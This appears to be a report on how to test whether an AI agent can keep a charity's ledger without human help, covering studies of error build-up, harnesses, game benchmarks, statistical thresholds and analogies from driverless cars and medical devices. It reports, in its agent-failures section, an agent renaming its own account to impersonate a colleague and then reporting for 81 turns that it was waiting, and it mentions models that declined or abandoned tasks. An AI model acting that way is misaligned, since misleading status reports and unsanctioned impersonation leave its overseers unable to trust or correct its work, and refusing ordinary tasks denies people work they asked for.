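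Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were an exception. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task, may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also start each turn without their earlier reasoning, and the researchers saw no sign that they referred back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped non-thinking models, but telling those models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

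Most leading systems now reason before answering, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than these results suggest. But a model can ignore its past mistakes without correcting them. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model added the correct number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong and would still need fixing in a ledger.

Written reasoning also allowed models to do far more steps in one answer. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without it, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed to add more than six. These are 2025 models, and the researchers point out that success at this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

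The same kind of experiment would work for the charity. The tester gives the agent the same month of requests twice. In one run, each edit starts from the ledger and records as the agent left them. In the other, a program restores both to a correct state after every edit. If the agent gets 98% of edits right with the resets and 93% without them, its own earlier errors lowered its accuracy by five percentage points. That difference also roughly shows how much the bookkeeper has been helping by cleaning up between requests.

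### Losing the place in long outputs

In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) tested a simpler requirement, applying the same operation to every line of a long list. The models did sums, sorted short lists of codes, looked up words and rearranged tables. Input and output together ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens per test.

Averaged over seven open-weight models, accuracy was 62.8% lower on the longest documents than on the shortest. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 90.9% of items right on the shortest documents and 55.4% on the longest. It processed 41 of the 240 longest documents without error. The next best, a large Qwen3.5 model, processed 11 without error, a smaller Qwen3.5 processed two, and the other four models processed none.

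Errors were clustered in these results too. Each document had hundreds or thousands of items, so if DeepSeek had made errors independently at its average rate, almost no document would have been perfect, but 17% were. At the longest length, its accuracy was 96.1% on sums and 26.2% on tables, so an average over tasks is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one task.

Many errors came from the models losing their place. When the researchers removed the line numbers, accuracy on the longest sorting and lookup tasks fell by about two thirds, partly because one skipped line put every later answer in the wrong position. In the sorting task, the models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong codes, which suggests that they still understood the operation. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the items and splitting the work into small pieces. If people in an office do this by hand,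 they are doing part of the job, and the tester should record it as human help.

The study probably understates what the best systems can do, because the researchers told the models not to think and switched thinking off where they could. They also left out proprietary models, which in pilot runs often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Leaving them out was reasonable for a study of how accuracy changes with length, but in an unaided test those incomplete runs would count as failures.

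### Where errors enter an agent's run

Agents have more ways to go wrong, because they choose their own actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some software was. Instead of looking for Alex in the company chat, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person glancing at the screen in the first few minutes could have corrected this, but someone looking later would have seen little more than an agent waiting.

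The researchers examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. Half of these faults occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the failure usually became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, such as a search result that contradicted an agent's belief. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

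If this is typical, a user who checks only an agent's opening plan may be preventing a large share of its failures.

The figures need some caution. Another language model, Claude, did the annotation, and contrary evidence is easier to recognise when one knows that the run failed. In 37 of 88 runs, Claude placed the fault earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, though the two labels don't mean quite the same thing. The sample also contains only failed runs, so the study can't show how often agents recover. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs and no response removed the error, but runs in which a response worked would mostly have succeeded and so stayed out of the sample.

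A text search of the records, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, showed that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Someone grading only the answers would have blamed the agents' reasoning. These failures still count against the AI system, but a more capable model might not have prevented them.

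### When the harness supplies the reliability

A harness can also prevent failures by splitting a job into parts or checking each part before the next begins. It is then unclear whether to credit the model with the resulting reliability.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. With *n* pieces on each side, the solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 moves for 12 pieces a side. The prompt contained the best strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

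Asking for each move in a new session that shows only the current position keeps earlier errors out of the model's context, but it also means that nothing later in the run can correct a wrong move. The researchers found that errors were concentrated at a few hard steps, where OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on the longer puzzles. Voting among several answers doesn't help at such a step. Taking the majority of three independent answers raises accuracy from 90% to about 97%, but lowers it from 40% to 35% if the model keeps making the same mistake.

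The LEAD harness first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they differ, LEAD has the model play eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards sequences that contradict the moves already made, then counts votes for the current move until one option leads by three. Playing ahead can reveal that a move leads to trouble. With 12 pieces a side, o4-mini never solved the puzzle when prompted for single moves. It solved the puzzle 16% of the time with voting and 56% with LEAD. With 13 pieces a side, single moves still never worked, and LEAD succeeded 76% of the time.

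Different models had trouble with different steps, so a person or a second model could make a failing run succeed by getting one hard step right, even without being better overall.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, applied a similar idea to computer work. Their harness divides a job among three roles. A manager sets the next subtask, an executor carries it out in a new session, and an auditor inspects the resulting files or screens but may not change them. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has found evidence for it. The same model normally plays all three roles, so the gains below don't come from adding a stronger model.

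| Model and benchmark | Ordinary harness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, part of OSWorld 2.0 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

The first gain is 33 more tasks out of 114. The last two gains are much less certain because each is only five or six more tasks. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra computing that three roles require.

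Other evidence on harnesses is mixed. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports improvements in all nine combinations of model and benchmark when only the harness changed. The largest was from 44.4% to 85.0%, for GLM-5. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which is closer to the charity's work, switching harnesses raised the average score of eight models by only 1.2 points. Most of that gain came from Grok 4.5, which improved by 7.5 points, while Claude Fable 5 lost 0.8. A charity therefore can't assume that a harness that helped one model will help the model it uses.

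Automatic checking and splitting are part of the AI system, so an unaided test should leave them on, but the score then doesn't describe the model alone. Someone who reads that Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 80.7% and then installs it in an ordinary harness should expect something closer to 51.8%. The reliability also depended on the model, because the model did the auditing, and a weaker one in the same harness might approve bad work.

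The tester also has to check which parts of an automated system depend on people. In LEAD, people wrote the strategy and decided what counted as a step, which is easy for a puzzle with fixed rules but may take expert knowledge in a real job. In LongHorizon-Harness, the model chooses the subtasks, but the manager can stop and ask the user for information or permission. In an unaided test, such a request should get only the standard automatic reply.

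An auditor that uses the same model as the executor may miss the same errors. Starting the auditor in a new session and having it look at the files should help, since checking a result is often a different task from producing it. But if the model gets the rule for recording foreign currency wrong, the executor may make a wrong entry and the auditor may accept it. The tester can plant errors in the executor's work and measure how many the auditor catches, as with a human reviewer, and then repeat the test with a different model as the auditor.

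## What carries over between games and language-model work

Before testing its own agent, the charity might look at existing evidence from game-playing programs and from repeated language-model tasks such as the DELEGATE-52 relay. The table compares the two kinds, and the last column shows which of the charity's six required properties the evidence can support.

| Feature | Games | Repeated language-model tasks | Property the evidence can support |
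|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the goal | The rules define a win | Complete instructions in most tests, often vague ones in an office | Exact execution of a clear instruction |
| Certainty of the score | The rules decide the result | A program compares the output with a reference and can miss errors | Exact execution, though a player can win despite small errors |
| Number of trials | Thousands for chess engines, often one for a long video game | Usually tens or hundreds | Exact execution at a high pass mark, if there are enough trials |
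| Presence of an opponent | Usual, and the opponent may look for weaknesses | Rare | None directly, since staying within permissions needs its own attacks |
| Whether errors persist | Until the game ends | Into all later work | Recovering from errors, if the system can see that something went wrong |
| Match between test and use | Close for a chess engine, poor for office work | Closer to office work, but with artificial edits | Whichever property the test exercises, for similar work |
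| Ease of excluding human help | Easy during play, harder for help built into the harness | Easy in an automatic relay, hard in ordinary use | Noticing errors unaided, if nobody points them out |

Three of the six properties are largely missing from both kinds of evidence. A chess program has nobody to ask and no private files to avoid, and a model in a relay with complete instructions has no vague requests to interpret.

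Small errors also affect the two kinds of evidence differently. A chess program can play two slightly inferior moves out of 40 and still win, so the result won't reveal them, but two wrong entries out of 40 make a ledger wrong. A high winning rate is therefore weaker evidence of exact execution than a high relay score, even though the result of each game is more certain.

Language models that play games share features with both other game-playing systems and language models doing other work. The game's rules still determine the score, but the player is the kind of system that might also keep a ledger, with a harness, a limited memory and earlier mistakes in its context.

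### Chess on Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 so that language models could play each other. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, a Chess.com article on the launch, quotes an announcement that models were then doing "not very well" at games. According to Chessdom, the models in the first chess contest received only text and had no tools. Nothing checked beforehand that their moves were legal, so the contest also tested whether they could follow the rules, which a conventional engine's software handles for it.

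OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, but that was a knockout event, so the result is weak evidence of which model was best. The leaderboard is better evidence because every model plays every other. Google promised over a hundred matches per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, while Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying 40 or more. If a match is one game, the standard error of a pair's average score is at most 5 percentage points with 100 matches and 8 with 40. Either number is enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to separate two close rivals.

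HKU SPACE's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), a repost of a Google announcement from February, ranked Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash highest at chess. Developers have released much stronger models since then. The ranking compares language models only with each other, so it doesn't show how they would do against Stockfish.

The same update added poker and Werewolf, in which players talk and vote to find the enemies hidden among them. According to Google's post, good Werewolf players spot contradictions between what others say and how they vote, and use them to build agreement with teammates. A win is therefore a team effort, even though no human plays. Kaggle would have to vary a model's teammates over many games to find out what that model contributed.

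### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games whose rules the player isn't told. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to experiment to learn what these actions do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

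The score depends on how few moves the AI needs. For each level it completes, it gets

**(*h*/*a*)²**

where *a* is the number of moves it took and *h* is the number that a middling player took, among the people who finished the level on their first try. The foundation caps the score for levels on which the AI beats the human figure. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an AI that finished only the first one at that pace would score 1.7%.

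When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6 (as rescored by the foundation in April). The model could have got that score by finishing a few early levels slowly, so it doesn't mean the model solved one game in 200.

The foundation contrasts these scores with human performance, saying people "can solve 100% of the environments". But ten people tried each game, and the foundation could keep a game if at least two of them finished it. A typical person would score much lower than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

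At release, the official leaderboard gave models only a short general prompt, because a harness can contain its designer's solutions. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also tested a harness from Duke University that let a model search its own history with code. The Duke team had built it while working with three of the public games. On a variant of one other game, the harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

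The first of those results shows that the model could read the grid and play through the interface, so its earlier failure was partly superficial. The second shows that the harness helped on only one of the two games, so a tester who had tried it on just one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results for one model with two general-purpose harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The games came from a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

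| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best from each column, and they come from different effort settings. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that reasons privately loses its conclusions after each move, while one that doesn't has to write them where it can see them later.

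OpenAI had found a similar problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with its finding.

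Nobody helped Astra during play, and the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games, so both scores are unaided. However, they belong to different AI systems. The 99.9% score is good evidence that the model can learn such games when it can remember its own thinking, and the 62.7% score measures how much of that ability remains without this memory.

Much of the improvement also came from the model. With retained reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored nearly 100% on unpublished games that the foundation had made harder. But a tester has to use the same harness for both models to compare them. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

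A harness can also let a model write its own tools. In a third setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. It wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of the model and its tools. That is right for comparisons with people who had no computer, but an operator can credit the tools to the AI system because Astra wrote them during the run. The Duke harness is different because people designed it beforehand.

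Other companies have since claimed similar scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The claim needs independent confirmation on the unpublished games, because even replaying human moves earns a perfect score on the public ones.

ARC Prize says Astra's results don't prove general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The charity has another reason for caution, because a model playing ARC-AGI-3 can confirm its guess about the goal when it reaches the next level, while an agent that misreads a vague email gets no such signal from the ledger.

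### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

A Pokémon game takes a person about 25 hours and a language model days or weeks. The player must explore towns and caves, win battles, solve puzzles and remember what it learned much earlier. Anthropic began promoting the game as a test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and an independent developer soon set up a rival run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Run | What the harness supplied | Known human involvement | Outcome |
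|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, 2025 | Data from the game's memory, a map of explored areas, helper agents and a critic | The developer changed the harness during the run and gave hints | Finished |
| Later Gemini, *Blue*, 2026 | No map or ready-made helpers, but the model could write code | Harness design | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.6, *Red*, 2026 | Notes, marked walkable squares and other visual aids | Harness design | Stuck near the end |
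| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red*, 2026 | Similar, plus zoom and saved screenshots | The developer added tools before the run | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed*, 2026 | Screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids | No protocol published | Finished |

At one point in 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far through Pokémon as Claude, in about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?* argues that the runs couldn't show that Gemini was the better player, because Gemini had clearer labels and a text map, and both models struggled to read the screen. Gemini's developer agreed that the runs were not comparable.

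The developer's own account, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), says he never gave Gemini specific hints, except when he told it to talk to a certain character twice. Bradshaw describes another hint, from when Gemini was stuck in a maze. The developer told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but Gemini left the floor anyway. He then added a second copy of Gemini to plan routes, and its routes got the first copy through. The same model did all the route planning, but a person noticed that it was stuck, found the cause and designed the remedy. For the second run, the developer promised not to intervene unless a technical limit made progress impossible.

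Waiting before helping an AI system can reveal abilities that stepping in would hide. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a post about Claude Opus 4.5, reports that viewers often declared the run doomed and called for the developer to step in, but Claude eventually found the way out. If he had stepped in each time, nobody would have known that Claude could recover. Claude was very slow, though, and spent about 50,000 steps in one building because it kept ignoring a key on the floor. People in an office would not wait that long for it to recover.

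Opus 4.6 then spent months on puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* explains that the developer gave Opus 4.7 a zoom tool, but it could see the switches without the tool, so better vision is a plausible reason for the win. Opus 4.7 also happened to throw away an item that earlier Claudes had used to leave caves, which made them lose their progress on the puzzles. The post reports no test of the older models with the new tools, so one successful run can't show how much of the win was due to the model, the harness or luck.

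Removing help gives clearer evidence of what a model can do by itself. A later Gemini model finished the game without the map and the ready-made helpers, which showed that not all Gemini models need them. Anthropic removed even more help with Fable 5, which it says finished *FireRed* using only raw screenshots.

The model can still get help from its training data, which includes many guides to the official games. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze built a similar harness, and Fable 5 won its first badge in 1,785 turns. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on knowledge of Pokémon, but the model wrote down an errand involving a particular parcel 141 turns before it received the parcel in the game.

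The blogger then tried *The Brave Wanderer*, an unofficial game that probably had no guides in the training data. In 2,000 turns, qingze reports, Fable 5 got as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in *FireRed*. qingze ran each game only once, and the unofficial game has a harder opening map, so knowledge of the guides may explain only part of the gap. An operator can count such knowledge as part of the AI system if the work will use it. The charity's agent may know standard accounting software well and still struggle with project codes that one bookkeeper invented.

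### Whether other work will follow chess

Chess programs were once weaker than people, then useful partners, and are now far stronger than any person playing alone. Many people expect other work to go the same way. *Cyborg periods* gives a careful version of this view. The essay is based mostly on the ideas of Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote the case for testing teams first. It divides the history of each kind of work into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, a human-AI team beats both people and AI working alone. In the AI period, the AI does about as well as the team, and people add almost nothing or make the results worse.

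In Kulveit's account, each kind of work changes at its own time. Some work may skip the cyborg period, and some may never reach the AI period. These exceptions make the account hard to refute, and it works better as a description of change than as a forecast. It does imply that we can't use evidence from chess to work out when bookkeeping will change.

A three-way comparison can show which period a kind of work is in, because teams in the cyborg period show what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. But if a team does worse than the AI alone, the AI period hasn't necessarily begun, because the team's members may only lack practice and feedback.

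The pseudonymous writer Gwern is much more pessimistic about teams. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes him as saying the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go, after which the human became a "net liability". The post's headline gives a general limit of ten years, which isn't in the quoted passage.

Gwern is right that there was no reason to expect chess engines to stop improving while people were still useful. His dates for when people stopped helping are less certain because, as he notes, the centaur tournaments stopped, and without them nobody measured this. The later draws in correspondence chess don't settle it. For Go, he relies mainly on how far programs had pulled ahead of people, but a much weaker player can still spot a rare disaster, as a novice could when KataGo falls for the ring attack.

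A commenter on the post objects that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern answers that Garry Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen made the same generalisation when it favoured human-machine teams. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't show that the generalisation is sound. Poker and ARC-AGI-3 weaken the objection about full information, since the player lacks important facts in both. They don't weaken the objection about limited options, because both still have definite goals and an automatic score.

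*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) provides evidence from outside games. In August 2025, Anthropic staff who were not robotics experts programmed a four-legged robot. On four tasks, a team without AI took 361 minutes and a team with Claude took 181. The Claude model of the time couldn't do the work alone. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did the four tasks in under 10 minutes. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task.

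This resembles what happened in chess, only faster, but there was just one human team of each kind. Anthropic also didn't test people working with Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show whether a person would still have improved its work. Opus 4.7 failed to make the robot bring back a beach ball, which a more experienced researcher managed to program, so even within this small project the AI had taken over only some of the tasks.

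Testers could compare the three positions by repeating the three-way comparison in one kind of work as AI improves.

| Position | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit: each kind of work changes at its own time | The team is best for a while, then no better than the AI, at a different date from other work | The AI catches up with teams in most kinds of work at about the same time |
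| Gwern: people soon become a liability | Practised experts lower the AI's score, and continue to do so with newer models | Experts still raise the score after several generations of better models |
| The objection: closed games don't generalise | The AI matches the team on complete, checkable tasks, but the team wins when facts are missing or the goal is vague | The team's advantage disappears in both versions |

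The charity could try the last comparison on a small scale. The tester would prepare two versions of the same requests, one as staff wrote them and one with every missing detail filled in, and give the agent each version with and without the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper raised accuracy by eight points on the original requests but not at all on the completed ones, the objection would hold for this office, and her remaining value would be in finding out what people meant. If she didn't raise accuracy on either, the result would match what Gwern expects, at least for this bookkeeper and this agent.

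## Deciding from the results: how many runs and what threshold

After the tests, the charity has to decide whether to let its agent keep the ledger unaided, keep the bookkeeper as the agent's supervisor, or reject the agent. Besides the agent's success rate, the charity needs to decide how much error it can accept and check that it ran enough tests to detect more than that.

### How the threshold changes the verdict

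A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, depends heavily on that rate. In 2025 METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its original task suite and put the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. A task that takes a skilled person two hours is within the 50% horizon but well beyond the 80% horizon, and the curve through those two points gives the model about a 63% chance of completing it.

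| Measurement | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite, 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised suite, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, revised suite, May 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

Horizons have grown a lot since 2025, but Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is still less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR largely accepts the point and says, in a note on the limits of its method (METR, 2026), that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

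Extending Opus 4.5's original curve to 98% gives a horizon of about 22 seconds. That number is unreliable because the curve has only two parameters and METR fitted it to the whole range of tasks, not to the top end. Even the 50% horizon is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The later Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

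The kind of task matters as much as the threshold. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that AI succeeded 80% of the time on real work tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's is probably because METR times people who are new to the project, while a company's own experts would often finish the same task much faster.

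An average can also hide large differences between tasks within one workplace. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. But they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A company with those results might let agents monitor training runs alone but keep a person involved in writing the code, which it couldn't do if it made one decision for all tasks.

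### The rule of three

Suppose the charity tests its agent on separate weeks of work, about 50 edits each, and counts a week as a failure if any entry is wrong at the end. If fewer than 2% of weeks fail, more than 92% of four-week months will be right (0.98⁴), which is above the 90% the charity claims. The tester needs to know how many weeks to run.

If the true failure rate is *q* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

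**(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, which gives

***q* ≈ 3/*n***

If an agent completes *n* runs without failing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. The 95% means that an agent that failed at that rate or more often would complete *n* runs without failing at most 5% of the time.

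For a limit of 2%, the rule gives 150 runs, and the exact formula gives 149. One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3, so a test that allows two failures needs about 315 runs. At one run a week, even the 150-run test would take nearly three years, so the charity would have to use copies of the ledger, with past or invented requests that the agent has never handled.

The longer test is often worth the expense, because the shorter one rejects many good agents.

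| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 149 runs | Chance of at most two failures in 315 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 79% |

The tester has to choose one of these tests beforehand. Someone who runs 149 weeks, sees a failure, and extends the test to about 236 weeks and then to about 315 gives the agent three chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

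Stricter pass marks require many more runs. The charity wants 99.9% of edits executed exactly, and showing that takes about 3,000 edits without an error. A grader's mistakes also matter more at this level. METR points out that if 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken, no model can score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon will come out as zero.

### Runs that share a cause of failure

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. METR runs each task six times, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

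Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

**effective runs = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)**

Here *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 if their results are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third of tasks, *ρ* is about 0.67. Six runs of one task then provide about as much information as 1.4 runs of different tasks. If the charity's agent were equally consistent, 150 runs, six for each of 25 different weeks, would provide about as much information as 35 runs of different weeks. If none of them failed, the charity could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 9%.

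Different tasks can share a cause of failure too. An agent that misunderstands refunds will fail every week that contains one, but testing it on 149 weeks without refunds won't reveal the problem. So the test weeks should vary as real weeks do, and include year-end, new projects, staff who write badly and suppliers who invoice in foreign currency. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, so more runs of its existing tasks would not be a substitute. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%.

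### The cost of an error

A 2% failure rate may be acceptable for sorting receipts but not for paying salaries. A success rate counts every failure equally, so the operator has to consider separately how much harm a failure would do. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's benchmark partly for its lack of realism, and quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks are "punishing".

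Let *u* be the failure rate when the AI works unaided, *s* the failure rate after review, *C* the average cost of a failure and *R* the cost of reviewing one run. The operator should remove the reviewer when

**(*u* − *s*) × *C* < *R***

The left side is the cost of the extra failures, and the right side is what the operator saves. Suppose the agent spoils 2% of weeks alone and 0.5% under review, and the bookkeeper's weekly half-hour check costs $10. If a spoiled week costs $400 to put right, the extra failures cost 1.5% of $400, or $6 a week, and the charity should drop the check. If a spoiled week costs $4,000, the extra failures cost $60 a week, and the charity should keep it. The break-even point is a spoiled week that costs about $667.

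The charity can include the option of rejecting the agent by comparing the total cost of each arrangement. The table assumes that the bookkeeper would charge $100 to do the week's entries herself and would spoil 0.3% of weeks. It ignores the agent's running costs.

| Cost of a spoiled week | Agent unaided | Agent with review | Bookkeeper alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $8 | $12 | $101 | Agent unaided |
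| $4,000 | $80 | $30 | $112 | Agent with review |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $510 | $400 | Bookkeeper alone |

The average cost of a failure is hard to estimate when a few failures are much worse than the rest. Suppose most spoiled weeks cost $400, but one in 100 leads to a false report to a funder and the loss of a $100,000 grant. The average is then about $1,400, so the charity should keep the check. Better still, it could have the bookkeeper check only the entries that go into funders' reports.

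The failure rates are also uncertain. An agent that spoiled two of 315 test weeks has an observed rate of 0.6%, but the test only shows that the true rate is below 2%. A cautious operator will use 2% in the formula. Doing so favours keeping the reviewer, which seems right when removing the reviewer is harder to undo than waiting.

The cost of review can also change as the agent improves. METR expects that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work. Some requirements shouldn't go into this calculation. The charity required the agent to stay within its permissions in every run, and an agent that reads private personnel files has failed even if nobody loses any money.

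### Driverless cars

The rule of three explains why it has been so hard to show that driverless cars are safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how much test driving would be needed to match human drivers in the United States, who then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, the number of miles the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* confirms that this was Kalra and Paddock's figure. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about 12 and a half years to drive that far.

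Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before self-driving cars went on sale. They called for other ways of testing, and for regulations that could adapt as evidence came in.

Much of the early testing also had a safety driver at the wheel. If the driver brakes just in time to prevent a collision, the mile counts as crash-free, even though the car alone would have crashed. The record therefore measures the car and driver together. Developers can estimate what the car would have done alone by simulating the seconds after each takeover, but the estimate depends on how well they simulate other road users.

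Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has much better evidence. It reported 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than it estimated human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, and the miles came from a few cities that it chose. There were also too few miles to compare death rates reliably, since human drivers would have had only one or two deaths over that distance. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provided useful evidence sooner. The charity could likewise count small errors, such as a wrong project code, while it waits for evidence about rare, expensive ones.

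Even these miles aren't fully unaided in the sense used for the ledger agent, because a Waymo car can request guidance from a remote worker in unclear situations. They are evidence that the cars drive safely with that service available.

### An autonomous eye test

Medical regulators have long asked for separate evidence about software alone and software used by a doctor. For programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration describes two kinds of study. A stand-alone study compares the program's marks with the correct diagnosis. A reader study tests whether doctors interpret scans better with the program than without it. The stand-alone study can't replace the reader study, because doctors may ignore correct marks or follow wrong ones.

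In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first such device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image, so evidence that it helped eye doctors would have been irrelevant.

The trial tested the program in the conditions where clinics would use it, enrolling 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training. An independent centre then graded each patient's eyes from more detailed images, without seeing the program's result. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the program detected 87.2% of those who had more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% beforehand.

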